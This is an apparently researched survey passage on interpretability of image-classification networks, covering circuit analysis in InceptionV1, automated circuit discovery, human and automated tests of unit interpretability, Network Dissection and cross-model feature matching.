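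The curve circuit requires much more. Given one earlier unit that detects small curves in some orientation and another that detects them in the opposite orientation, a later unit needs seven positive weights from the first and seven negative weights from the second. Independent draws would produce this pattern with a probability of 1 in 16,384, so the expected number of qualifying units among 480 is about 0.03. They would almost certainly not produce ten such units, one for each orientation, even if the earlier units already detected small curves. The argument is stronger for a circuit that spans several layers, because independent draws in one layer do not depend on what units in the previous layer respond to.

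So training must have organised these weights. Training can also organise a layer's weights around whatever a random layer beneath it computes. Orderly connections across several successive layers are therefore better evidence than orderly connections between only two. Even then, only an experiment on accuracy can show that the network would classify worse with random weights in those layers.

The role of the labels is also less clear than the role of training. Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) offer a general explanation for symmetric weights in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*. They prove that if a network's function respects a symmetry, such as mirroring left and right, then each of its layers must too, apart from inactive units. The proof assumes that the function determines the weights, except for harmless changes such as reordering the units. Nobody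 has proved that this assumption holds for deep ReLU networks, which include InceptionV1.

Shahverdi and colleagues also trained small networks on CIFAR-10, some to classify the images and others to reproduce them, and penalised departures from mirror symmetry in the second half of training. When the first layer used tanh, a smooth alternative to ReLU, most first-layer filters in both kinds of network were either symmetric or came in mirrored pairs, sometimes with the signs reversed. The networks that reproduced images were trained without labels, so mirrored or rotated weights are good evidence of adaptation to the data but weak evidence of adaptation to the task. As with the single units, the dog-head circuit is better evidence of adaptation to the task than the curve circuit.

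### What the diagrams leave out

Each curve detector has many small weights that no one has explained. Voss and colleagues say they don't know how much these weights matter, but that they could matter a lot because some units respond to several different features. The hand-set network offers some reassurance for curves, because it reproduced the detectors' main responses using weights with a known purpose.

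Another problem arises because curve detectors sit behind a bottleneck, a small layer that squeezes many units into fewer channels before the 5×5 filter. Its channels tend to mix several features, so researchers multiply the two sets of weights together and read the result as a direct connection, which ignores the ReLU between them. Voss and colleagues give an example where ignoring ReLU goes badly wrong. Unit 3b:345 detects object boundaries by combining high-low frequency detectors that face opposite ways. Let p be the amount of fine detail on the left and q the amount on the right. A simplified boundary unit computes

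ReLU(p − q) + ReLU(q − p).

If only one side has fine detail, the result is 1. Without the two ReLUs, the expression becomes (p − q) + (q − p), which is always zero. Fine detail would seem to have no effect on the unit if one looked only at the multiplied-out weights, but its effect is strong and depends on where it is. The simplified dog-head circuit has the same form, so one has to read it a layer at a time.

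Units with several meanings also make weights harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues note in "Zoom In" that if two connected units each have five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Reading a weight also requires a description of the units at both ends. In 2020, Olah counted about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units as quite well understood, so this method could not be used on much of the network.

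The published circuits are also a selection. In the article on equivariance, Olah and colleagues say they chose four curve detectors, a quarter-turn apart, because the detectors had clean weights and were evenly spaced. To check that they weren't fooling themselves, they trained a new network in which half the units had 16 rotated copies by design. Its accuracy was very poor, but the layer corresponding to mixed3b contained curve detectors, boundary detectors and detectors for the way fur parts. The design guaranteed rotated copies but not which features would be copied, so the appearance of curves and fur counts as a successful prediction, though one judged by eye.

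### Circuits found by program

To avoid choosing examples by hand, several teams have written programs that select the units and connections. Most of these programs switch off parts of the network and record what changes. The closest automated counterpart to *Curve Circuits* is *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), which examines a vision transformer, a newer design that cuts the image into patches and exchanges information between them. In one of the circuits it describes, colour-contrast features feed a line detector, line detectors feed a curve detector, and curves and lines together feed a detector for more complex curves. The same order was reported for InceptionV1, which has a very different layout. An earlier automated study, *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022), found that one unit's responses to arcs at different rotations depended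 on separate sets of weights, while its responses to arcs of different sizes depended on the same set.

Bozoukov found a partial match for the dog-head circuit using learned directions instead of units. He traced one feature for left-facing animals and one for right-facing animals in mixed4b to a single animal-face feature in mixed4c, which in turn led to features for white fluffy dogs and dogs' legs. The left-facing and right-facing features merge as "Zoom In" describes, but this is one example, and it doesn't test whether the two pathways inhibit each other.

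Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, measured the effect of removing circuits from several convolutional networks. Their program starts from units that respond unusually strongly to a given image, silences each one, and finds the units in the next layer whose activations fall most. In ResNet-50, removing the circuits found this way cut the average class score before softmax from 17.17 to 6.41. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units lowered it to 15.66, and removing units from outside the circuits lowered it to 16.12. Some of this gap is due to the selection method, since the program picks units that are active for the given image.

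Kwon and colleagues also found strong connections between units that seemed to have nothing in common. Their program removes these by keeping a connection only if the images that most excite the two units overlap enough. The resulting circuits are readable partly because the program removes connections that people would find hard to read. People who drew the early diagrams by hand may have made them more readable in the same way, using their judgement instead of a threshold.

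Chen, Li and Peng (2026) make the most direct correction to the early method in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*. They trained a second network to imitate part of a vision transformer's computation using a large set of sparse features, and read the weights between those features. Some large weights joined features that rarely occur in the same image, so those weights could rarely have an effect. To account for this, they multiplied each weight by the fraction of cases in which both features are active. They then tested the rankings from the original and adjusted weights on 50 ImageNet classes, by fixing the ten highest-ranked features for each class at their average activation.

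| Features fixed at their average | Accuracy, CLIP | Accuracy, transformer trained on ImageNet labels |
|---|---|---|
| none | 60% | 70% |
| ten at random | 66% | 66% |
| ten with the largest raw weights | 48% | 60% |
| ten with the largest reweighted values | 22% | 44% |

CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, gained six points of accuracy when the team fixed features at random. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, but the gap between the last two rows is large in both models. Raw weights are informative, but the largest ones are often the wrong ones to follow. This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the curve circuit, because small curves nearly always appear with large ones. It applies more to circuits in later layers, where many features never appear together.

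A circuit can also pass its tests on sample images and fail on inputs close to them. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) presents search methods that guarantee that a circuit agrees with the full network over a continuous range of inputs. On several vision models, the circuits found this way had substantially stronger guarantees than those from standard methods. No one has applied a comparable guarantee to the curve or dog-head circuits.

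Automated methods have so far supported the general picture that simple features feed into more complex ones, with the best match for curves. They have also weakened the assumption that a large weight between two named units marks an important connection. Chen and colleagues, like Kwon and colleagues, name each feature themselves by looking at the images that excite it most, so a wrong name at either end of a connection would still produce a wrong reading of the circuit.

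## Can people predict what a unit responds to?

The researchers who name a unit are usually also the ones who judge whether the name fits. A more independent check is to show other people the same kind of evidence and see whether they can predict how the unit will respond to new images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, designed a task that many later studies have adapted. A participant sees nine reference images that strongly activate a unit on one side of the screen and nine that activate it as little as possible on the other. Activation here means the unit's average over all positions in the image. Between the two sets are two new photographs, one from each extreme of the unit's range, and the participant picks the one that seems likely to activate the unit more. Guessing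 would be right 50% of the time.

Borowski and colleagues tested units of InceptionV1, using either photographs or feature visualizations (images optimized to excite the unit) as references. Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second.

| References | Correct with photographs | Correct with feature visualizations |
|---|---|---|
| nine strong and nine weak, first experiment | 92% | 82% |
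| nine strong and nine weak, second experiment | 91% | 72% |
| one strong, second experiment | 73% | about 65% |

Without references, participants were close to chance, so the references supplied the information. Experts on convolutional networks did no better than lay people. The team also compared randomly chosen units with hand-picked ones, most of which Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had identified as easy to interpret. The hand-picked units were only slightly easier, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is some evidence that published examples are not much easier to interpret than typical units, although ten participants are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

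The comparison favours photographs in one respect, because the two images to choose between are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to know how units behave on real images. Their result doesn't refute the argument that visualizations can show whether a unit responds to curves or to clocks, because an optimized image may isolate something that excites a unit but not help people much in predicting which photographs will excite it.

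### How a visualization can mislead

Geirhos and colleagues examined how far the two can come apart. In their altered InceptionV1, a unit responds to feathers in photographs but its visualization shows a doughnut. Let D and F be the activations of the network's existing doughnut and feather units, and let E be the output of a small added classifier, which gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for an optimized image. With a very large constant k, the added units compute, in simplified form,

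B = ReLU(D − k·E), C = ReLU(F − k·(1 − E)), A = B + C.

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0 and A equals F. During feature visualization, E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. The classifier was right 99.49% of the time. The two kinds of image are easy to tell apart because optimization starts from noise and its images never look much like photographs.

Their second method needs no classifier. Optimized images usually activate units much more strongly than any photograph does, so the team added units to one layer of ResNet-50 that output zero unless activations exceed the range photographs produce. All 512 units in the layer then had nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

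Someone has to tamper with a network to produce these effects, and there is no evidence that ordinary training builds such circuits. But the second method relies on the fact that, in ordinary networks too, optimization pushes units into a range that photographs never reach. The team's test on the unaltered InceptionV1 is still more relevant evidence. Visualizations and photographs of the same class affected most layers differently, although the similarity increased in the last third of the network.

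Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what extreme images can reveal. Someone who knows which images give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those two values are, can predict the halfway value for every other image and be wrong by at most half the range. No other rule can guarantee a smaller error, even for someone who knows that the function is a neural network. For any unit, there is another possible unit with the same two extreme images and values for which the halfway rule is wrong by half the range. The theorem concerns the worst case, and participants who scored 72% or 82% with visualizations clearly learned something from them. But their success depends on how trained units happen to behave, which only experiments can establish.

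*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that the constraints researchers set by hand to make visualizations look natural may add their own bias, and proposes a method meant to avoid this.

### Nine networks and less extreme photographs

For *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel ran the task online with more than 1,900 people, covering 767 units from nine networks. They collected over 130,000 responses, and 76,000 passed their quality checks. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional design with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

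Participants answered correctly about 80% of the time when the references were photographs, and accuracy differed little between networks. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets made units easier to predict, and no network scored higher than InceptionV1. Visualizations were less helpful than photographs in the networks tested with them, which did not include the vision transformers because the team made no visualizations for those.

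These figures come from the easiest version of the task, in which the two query images are the most extreme in the dataset. For ResNet-50 and a version of it trained with CLIP's method, the team repeated the experiment with query images from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply at the first of these steps, and with visualizations it fell almost to chance. Units that were easy to predict with the most extreme images were not reliably easy to predict with less extreme ones.

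This is a serious limit because a photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit strongly. It matters more because Oikarinen and Weng found in deletion experiments that less extreme images account for most of a unit's effect on the network. The drop has two possible explanations. Less extreme photographs may contain weaker versions of the same feature, like the flawed curves that weakly activate 3b:379, and people may find these hard to judge. Or the unit may respond to something else at lower activations. Zimmermann and colleagues argue against the second explanation because the distribution of activations has a single peak and tapers off smoothly. But a smooth distribution doesn't rule out a change in what the unit responds to, and such changes do happen, as in the ResNet-50 unit that goes from snow to dog-like animals.

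### Right answers by elimination

The 50% baseline is also a problem, because a participant who has no idea what a unit detects may notice that one query image resembles the weak references and pick the other. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this helps. They took trials from the 2023 study and replaced the strong references with images from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000, which reveal little about what excites it. Participants should have been at chance, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

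The baseline matters when comparing networks. The 2023 study found ResNet-50 slightly easier to predict than the transformer, at 83% against 80%. The order reverses when each network is measured from its own baseline, with ResNet-50 about 23 points above and the transformer about 27.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, defines the usefulness of an explanation as

P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it).

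By this measure, the photographs in Borowski and colleagues' first experiment raised accuracy by about 40 points, since participants without references were near 50%. The control experiment measures how much the strong references add when participants already have the weak ones, which is only about 23 points for ResNet-50. Someone who knows what a unit ignores does know something about the unit, but that knowledge doesn't support a claim such as "this unit detects dogs' heads".

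### A score that needs no participants

Testing every unit of InceptionV1 with people would cost around $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program. Their machine interpretability score works as follows:

1. Find the 200 images in ImageNet's training set that activate the unit most and the 200 that activate it least. Arrange them into 20 tasks, each with nine strong references, nine weak references, a strong query image q⁺ and a weak query image q⁻.
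2. Measure the similarity of each query image to each reference with DreamSim, a model fine-tuned to match people's judgements of how alike two pictures look.
3. For each query image q, compute Δ(q), its average similarity to the strong references minus its average similarity to the weak ones.
4. Turn the difference into a probability of choosing correctly, p = σ(α·(Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The constant α sets how confident the program is. The team fitted it to human results for 5% of the units.
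5. Average p over the 20 tasks.

Suppose q⁺ has an average similarity of 0.60 to the strong references and 0.30 to the weak ones, while q⁻ has 0.40 and 0.35. Then Δ(q⁺) is 0.30 and Δ(q⁻) is 0.05. Both images are more similar to the strong references than to the weak ones, but the margin is larger for q⁺, so p is above one half. If the margins were equal, p would be exactly one half.

The score's correlation with the 2023 human results was 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across single units. The team estimated that the correlation across units could reach only about 0.82, because each human score rests on about 30 answers and is therefore noisy. They also tested the score on units that no participant had seen. In InceptionV1 and ResNet-50, they selected the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and 236 new participants did the task. The high-scoring units had an average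 score of 0.99, and people found them easy. The low-scoring units had average scores of 0.63 in InceptionV1 and 0.59 in ResNet-50, and the participants' accuracy was close to these values.

The program then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and InceptionV1 had the highest. Much circuits research has therefore used a network whose units are unusually easy to predict on average, though people can barely predict some of them. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. Within networks, scores fell over the first fifth of the layers, rose through most of the rest and fell again near the end.

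These results cover only the two ends of each unit's activation range, and the 200 images at each end are less than 0.02% of ImageNet's training set. The score also uses weak references as the human task does, and elimination probably raises it too.

### Scores before and during training

The automated score made it practical to test an untrained network, which the human experiments had not included. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel scored a ResNet-50 with its random starting weights and again after each of 100 passes through ImageNet. They report that the untrained network already scored above chance. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, an earlier version of the work, describes the score as "substantially" above chance. Neither version gives the value, but the labels on the plot begin at 0.75, which suggests the score was above 0.70.

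The images that most strongly activated the untrained units suggested that these units depend heavily on colour. That would explain the result, because people can easily match nine greenish reference images to the greener of two photographs. It also means that a trained network's score should be compared with an untrained network's, not just with the 0.5 expected from guessing. A score of 0.85 is much less impressive by that comparison.

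After one pass through the data, the average score rose to about 0.93. The later layers improved most, while the early layers at first showed no improvement. This comparison with an untrained network is evidence that training changes what later units respond to in a way people can pick up on. Over the remaining passes, the score slowly fell while accuracy rose. Zimmermann and colleagues hypothesize that the network first learns simple, weakly useful detectors, such as one for blue, which makes a fish more likely, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to interpret. Because the score fell as the network got better at its task, it can't be used to measure how well units are adapted to that task.

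### Asking where and what

Colin and colleagues responded to the elimination problem by dropping the choice between two images. They used sparse autoencoders to find directions in the last layers of six vision transformers, and tested those as features instead of single units. Participants saw a feature visualization, nine photographs and heat maps showing where the feature was active. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph, and others described the feature in their own words. The analysis covered 377 people and about 13,400 responses.

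A click scored 50 if it landed on a spot of average activation and 100 if it was the best possible click. The larger of two transformers trained on labelled images had a median score of 86. Four general-purpose networks of similar size, trained on captions or on images alone, scored between 71 and 80. People's descriptions of features also agreed more for the network trained on labels. These results fit the idea that labels make late features more recognisable, but the networks also differed in their training images. The team also picked the features that mattered most for classifying ImageNet photographs, which may have favoured networks trained on labels.

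Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They felt surest about the features of DINOv2, one of the networks trained on images alone, but were least accurate at locating them. Researchers who rely on their own impression that a unit is understandable could make the same mistake.

Other recent work automates writing the description. Earlier programs either needed a ready-made list of concepts or gave broad descriptions that didn't identify which part of an image mattered. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, cut each image into patches and have a model write a caption for every patch. A language model proposes what a sparse-autoencoder feature responds to, based on the captions and activations for five images that strongly excite the feature. A language model then uses that description to predict the feature's activation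 on each patch of five other images that strongly excite it and five random ones. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

This is harder than choosing between two extremes, because a description has to say where in an image the feature will be active. But the language model has only the captions as input. A caption is likely to mention a dog but unlikely to mention fine detail on the left and smoothness on the right, so a high-low frequency detector could get a low score even though its function is clear. Chiaburu and colleagues compared their score with established measures of how interpretable such features are, and found that the measures didn't correlate with their score or with each other. A claim that one set of features is more interpretable than another may therefore depend on which measure the researcher chose.

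*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) also describes shortcuts in public data for evaluating explanations of language models, which someone could use to inflate automated scores. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), which produces verbal descriptions of neurons in the monkey visual system, raises the opposite concern that studies testing a neuron with only hundreds or thousands of images may miss what it responds to best, and so make it seem less interpretable than it is.

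### What a participant can get right without knowing

In the two-image task, participants can answer correctly even when they are wrong about what a unit detects. For example, a participant who mistakes a fur detector for a dog detector will still correctly choose a photograph of a dog, because the dog has fur. Borowski and colleagues write that they were often surprised that participants had found the right image, and didn't know how the participants had done it.

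A unit can also get a high score without having a single meaning. The reference images for unit 4e:55 might show several cats and several cars, and a participant could match a new image of either one without considering what cats and cars have in common. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) therefore measures how clear a unit's example images are separately from whether the unit has several distinct meanings, and checks both automated measures against studies with people.

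The task also measures only how well people predict the unit's own activation. If someone set every weight leading out of a curve detector to zero, participants would predict its responses just as well, although the unit could no longer affect the network's output.

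## Counting feature detectors across layers, tasks and models

The tests with people measure how predictable a unit is, but they don't name what it detects. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) wrote a program that does. It compares the places where a unit is most active with outlines of labelled things in photographs, and if the unit's activity overlaps enough with one kind of thing, it counts the unit as a detector of that thing. Because the program can do this for every unit in a layer, the team could compare whole layers and different training tasks, as well as the units of a trained layer with random directions in the same layer.

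### How a unit qualifies as a detector

The outlines come from Broden, an image collection with labels for 1,197 concepts, which are scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures or colours. Scene and texture labels cover whole images, and a program assigned the colour names. The other labels mark individual pixels. For each unit, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run all the Broden images through the trained network and record the unit's activation at every position.
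2. Find the threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
3. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of the label mask and mark the pixels where it reaches the threshold. Together, these pixels form the unit's region.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that lie in both the region and the concept's outlines, and divide by the number that lie in at least one of them. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU). The counts run over all images that have some label of the same category, such as any object label.
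5. Name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU, and call it a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

Suppose the images contain 1,000,000 pixels, of which 20,000 show dogs. The unit's region has 5,000 pixels, or 0.5% of the total. If 1,000 of those fall on dogs, then

IoU = 1,000 / (5,000 + 20,000 − 1,000) = 0.042,

and the unit counts as a dog detector. Yet 80% of its region lies outside any dog, and it misses 95% of the dog pixels.

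The cut-off is lenient, but less so than it looks from these percentages. Because the region is small, a unit whose whole region fell on dogs would score only 5,000 / 20,000 = 0.25. A region scattered at random would overlap with dogs on about 100 pixels and score 0.004, a tenth of the cut-off. But the program picks the best of 1,197 concepts, so each unit has many chances to match one.

Many units score far above the 0.04 cut-off. In a version of InceptionV1 trained on photographs of places, the best dog unit scored 0.203. Unit 759 in the same layer, mixed4e, scored 0.144 as an airplane detector but also responds to white ellipsoids, so a good score doesn't rule out a second function. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs changed the counts but not the order of the networks, so comparisons between counts are more reliable than the counts themselves.

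A unit's name also depends on the 0.5% cutoff in the second step. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) varied this cutoff in a longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. Two units that picked out paintings and horses at 0.5% both matched the colour brown best when the team included weaker activations. A unit's name describes its strongest responses, and Oikarinen and Weng's deletion experiments suggest that these account for only a small part of its effect.

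The program can also miss real detectors. Broden has no label for a curve at a given angle or for fine detail next to a smooth area, so the best-documented units in InceptionV1 would count as detectors only if they happened to match another label. Zhou and colleagues give the corner of a room as another missing concept. They add that a unit that detects one kind of chair leg would score poorly because the nearest label is the whole chair.

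### From colours to objects

The team used online raters to check the names given to units in AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5. Raters first decided whether descriptions written by other people fitted the image patches that most activated each unit. Units with a fitting description counted as interpretable. Other raters then judged the program's names for those units.

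| Layer | Units | Interpretable | Colour or texture | Object or part | Program's names that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 57 | 55 | 2 | 37% |
| conv2 | 256 | 126 | 98 | 22 | 56% |
| conv3 | 384 | 247 | 108 | 122 | 54% |
| conv4 | 384 | 258 | 91 | 144 | 59% |
| conv5 | 256 | 194 | 35 | 130 | 71% |

The remaining interpretable units responded to materials or whole scenes. For conv5, raters accepted 91% of the human descriptions and 71% of the program's, so the program does reasonably well but misnames many units.

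Object and part detectors make up 2% of the units in conv1 and 51% in conv5. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found a similar trend within the last few layers of VGG-16, a deeper network. They matched units to concepts using a 1% threshold and outlines drawn by another trained network. Units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of part, compared with 28 and 25 two layers earlier.

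Some of this trend would follow from the network's layout alone. A conv1 unit receives input from a patch too small to contain a dog, and later units have wider receptive fields even in an untrained network. The trend is therefore weak evidence of learning without a comparison to an untrained network. Bau and colleagues included an untrained AlexNet, which comes last in their charts of unique detectors (the number of different concepts a layer's units match), but they don't discuss it. Other researchers have since reported face-selective units in untrained networks.

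The timing is better evidence that training produces the detectors. In conv5 of AlexNet, object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, roughly one pass through the 2.4 million training photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues also saw their score rise most in the later layers during the first pass. Three more networks with different starting weights ended with similar numbers of detectors.

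Bau and colleagues found no stage at which conv5 consisted mainly of texture detectors that later turned into object detectors. However, Zhou and colleagues followed two individual units that first detected roads and later detected cars and airplanes. Broden also classes roads as objects, so a count by category doesn't show such changes.

### What a random rotation destroys

If a layer contains information about dogs and cars, one unit may respond to dogs and another to cars, or both may respond to mixtures. Bau and colleagues tested whether the units of a trained layer are special in this respect by replacing them with random directions. Let f(x) be the 256 activations of conv5 at one position. The team drew a random rotation Q in 256 dimensions and computed

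r = Q · f(x).

Each of the 256 numbers in r is a random weighted combination of the original units. Reversing the rotation recovers f(x) exactly, because QᵀQ is the identity matrix. If g is the rest of the network, then g(Qᵀ · r) = g(f(x)), so the network can classify every image exactly as before.

With only two units, D for dogs and C for cars, rotating by 45 degrees gives (D + C)/√2 and (D − C)/√2. Both directions respond to dogs and cars, but adding them and dividing the sum by √2 returns D.

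The number of unique detectors was 80% lower in the rotated layer, and smaller rotations reduced it less. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on networks trained on places and on ImageNet, and the number of detectors fell in both. To check that a network could learn to use the rotated layer, they kept the convolutional layers fixed and retrained the layers above from new starting weights. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.7% with the rotation and to 51.9% without it.

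The rotated layer serves the task almost equally well with far fewer detectors, so a high detector count can't by itself show that training gives later layers better representations for the task. Because the loss is the same before and after the rotation, the labels alone don't explain why features line up with single units. One likely reason is ReLU, which acts on each unit separately. An ordinary layer with ReLU could not output the rotated activations, because many of them would be negative.

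Batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations during training, gave a more natural example of the same separation. It raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but significantly reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate a layer's axes.

The rotation test seems to contradict *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which found no difference between single units and random directions in trained layers. The researchers collected the images that most strongly activated a unit or a random direction, first with handwritten digits and then with AlexNet and ImageNet photographs. The images in each set appeared to share a meaning, for both units and random directions. The researchers judged this by eye and gave no counts.

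Both observations can be correct because they concern different parts of the activation range. For example, if a direction is 0.8·H + 0.6·C, where H responds to heads, C responds to cars, and both reach at most 100, heads alone can raise its activation to 80 and cars alone to 60. If few images contain both, the strongest images will all show heads, and an observer will take the direction for a head detector. But if the threshold for the top 0.5% of activations is 50, many cars will also exceed it.

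In the earlier example of 1,000,000 pixels, suppose that heads cover 20,000 and that 1,500 of unit H's 5,000 region pixels fall on them. Its IoU is 1,500 / 23,500 = 0.064. If the direction has half as many pixels on heads, its IoU is 750 / 24,250 = 0.031, which is too low to count as a detector. Zhou and colleagues show a real case in which the top images for one combination of units looked like a consistent set of heads, but the combination's IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the best single unit's. Szegedy and colleagues themselves noted that the top images don't explain what happens on other inputs.

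The program's measure is better for this comparison because it uses more of each unit's range and doesn't rely on an observer finding a theme in ten photographs. By this measure, single units match nameable concepts much more often than random directions do. They aren't necessarily the best directions available, and sparse autoencoders can find more specific ones.

### Trained on objects, on scenes or without labels

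If labels shape the later layers, networks trained on different labels should have different detectors. In slides on the project, Zhou, Bau and colleagues, in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, give these counts of object detectors in the last convolutional layer:

| Training images and labels | AlexNet, detector units | AlexNet, different objects | ResNet, detector units | ResNet, different objects |
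|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places (scenes) | 81 | 40 | 774 | 84 |
| ImageNet (mostly objects) | 49 | 21 | 858 | 75 |

The ResNet layer has eight times as many units as AlexNet's, and so more chances to match a concept. Comparing training tasks within each network is therefore fairer than comparing the two networks. In both networks, training on scenes led to a wider variety of object detectors than training on objects did.

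This is surprising, because the scene labels don't name objects. The labels for VGG-16 include "airfield", "hangar" and "runway" but not "airplane". Yet Bau and colleagues found that its unit 150 detects airplanes. They tested the unit on ImageNet, which the network had never been trained on. A simple threshold on the unit's activation separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

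The usual explanation is that scenes consist of objects, so a network that must recognise an airfield benefits from detecting airplanes. By the same reasoning, a network trained to recognise objects should detect their parts. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) found more units that detect object parts in the ImageNet network and more that detect whole objects in the network trained on places. Many units in both networks seem to detect components of the labelled categories, as one would expect if the labels had shaped them.

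But the photographs differ as well as the labels. A picture of a kitchen contains many objects, while a typical ImageNet picture is centred on one. The extra object detectors could reflect what the pictures contain rather than how people labelled them. Separating the two explanations would require training networks on the same photographs with different labels, as Hermann and Lampinen did with shape, texture and colour.

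Networks trained without human labels offer a partial test of whether object detectors depend on labels. Bau and colleagues examined versions of AlexNet trained to solve jigsaw puzzles made from images, colour in grey photographs, put video frames in order or predict a video's sound. These networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors, and Bau and colleagues write on the project's website that none came close to the networks trained on ImageNet or Places labels. This suggests that labels help produce object detectors, though several of these networks also learned from different material, such as video.

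Bau and colleagues suggest that units represent whatever concepts the training task requires. For example, the network that predicts sound has units for people and cars, which make recognisable noises. Their other example, a colouring network with almost no colour detectors, is weaker because that network received only grey images during training, so it had no colour to detect whatever its task required.

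Object units can also form without any labels. In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues examined a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce new images that resemble its training images. Theirs learned to produce images of kitchens from unlabelled photographs. One of the network's middle layers had 19 units that matched objects such as ovens and chairs, and 41 that matched parts of objects. Representing ovens separately from other things apparently helps the network draw them convincingly.

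When Zhou and colleagues further trained an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on Places, 139 of the 256 units in conv5 kept their concept and 117 changed. One unit switched from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls, and two others switched from dogs to horses and cows. In most cases the old and new concepts had a similar shape, texture or colour. Training from places to objects instead turned several units into dog detectors. The later layers evidently adapt to a new task, or at least to its photographs, while reusing much of what they had already learned.

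Zhou and colleagues also tested how useful each network's last convolutional layer is for new collections of images by fitting a linear classifier to its output. Layers trained on Places did better on scenes, and layers trained on ImageNet did better on objects. Networks with more object detectors generally did better, but much of that correlation comes from the gap between networks trained with labels and those trained without. On some object-centred collections, the ResNet trained on ImageNet outperformed the one trained on Places despite having fewer kinds of object detector.

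Colour and texture detectors appear under nearly every kind of training, so they seem largely adapted to the data. The mix of object and part detectors in later layers depends on the combination of training task and images. Labels probably contribute to that mix, but we can't tell from these surveys how much.

### The same features in other networks

A feature that appears in only one network might be an accident of its starting weights or layout. Olah and colleagues offered anecdotal evidence that features recur, showing curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors from AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet. They warned that even stronger correlations between networks might not prove recurrence, since a unit for fur in one network could correlate with a unit for dogs' bodies in another. They wanted researchers to characterise a feature in each network separately and then show that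 the same weights build it.

No large study has met that standard, but several have replaced hand-picked examples with systematic matching. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) compared eight vision models, including both image classifiers and GANs. The method works in three steps:

1. Use a GAN to produce 1,600 images, record the GAN's own activations as it draws them, and run the images through a second model.
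2. For every pair of units, one from each model, compute the correlation between their activations over all images and positions. Matching positions matter because two units could respond to the same photographs but to different things in them.
3. Keep a pair only if each unit is among the other's five closest matches.

A unit in the GAN that has such a partner in every other model is a candidate for a shared feature. After merging near-duplicates, the researchers typically found about 50 shared concepts. Some were objects or parts, such as a fish, a hand or a person's head, and others were contours, shading or skin tone. To find out what the matched units had in common, the researchers optimized the GAN's input until those units became active. In one case the images showed that the shared concept was the colour red, although the photographs had suggested hats. This partly answers the worry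 about fur and dogs, but only for the few units that someone inspects.

About 50 concepts is a small number for models with thousands of units each, though requiring a match in every model is a strict test. Only one of the five non-generative models learned from ImageNet's class labels, while the others learned from captions or from images alone. A feature that all of them share can't depend on the class labels, so these matches are evidence of adaptation to the data. They make it less likely that researchers have imagined the features, but they are little help in working out what the labels add.

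The 2023 study had no untrained networks for comparison. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, added them. They applied a stricter version of the matching rule, in which each unit must be the other's single closest match, to vision transformers with 80 million to 5 billion weights. Pairs of untrained networks produced few matches, and the number didn't grow steadily with size. Between trained networks, the number of matches R closely followed

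R = c · N^α,

where N is the average number of units in the two networks and α lies between about 0.5 and 0.7. With α = 0.6, ten times as many units would give about four times as many matches, so the matched share of units would fall to 40% of what it was.

Dravid and colleagues explain the falling share with a simple model. It ranks features by importance, so that the feature of rank r has importance proportional to r^(−β), with β greater than 1. Let s(r) measure how cleanly a single unit isolates that feature. A network with N units then maximizes

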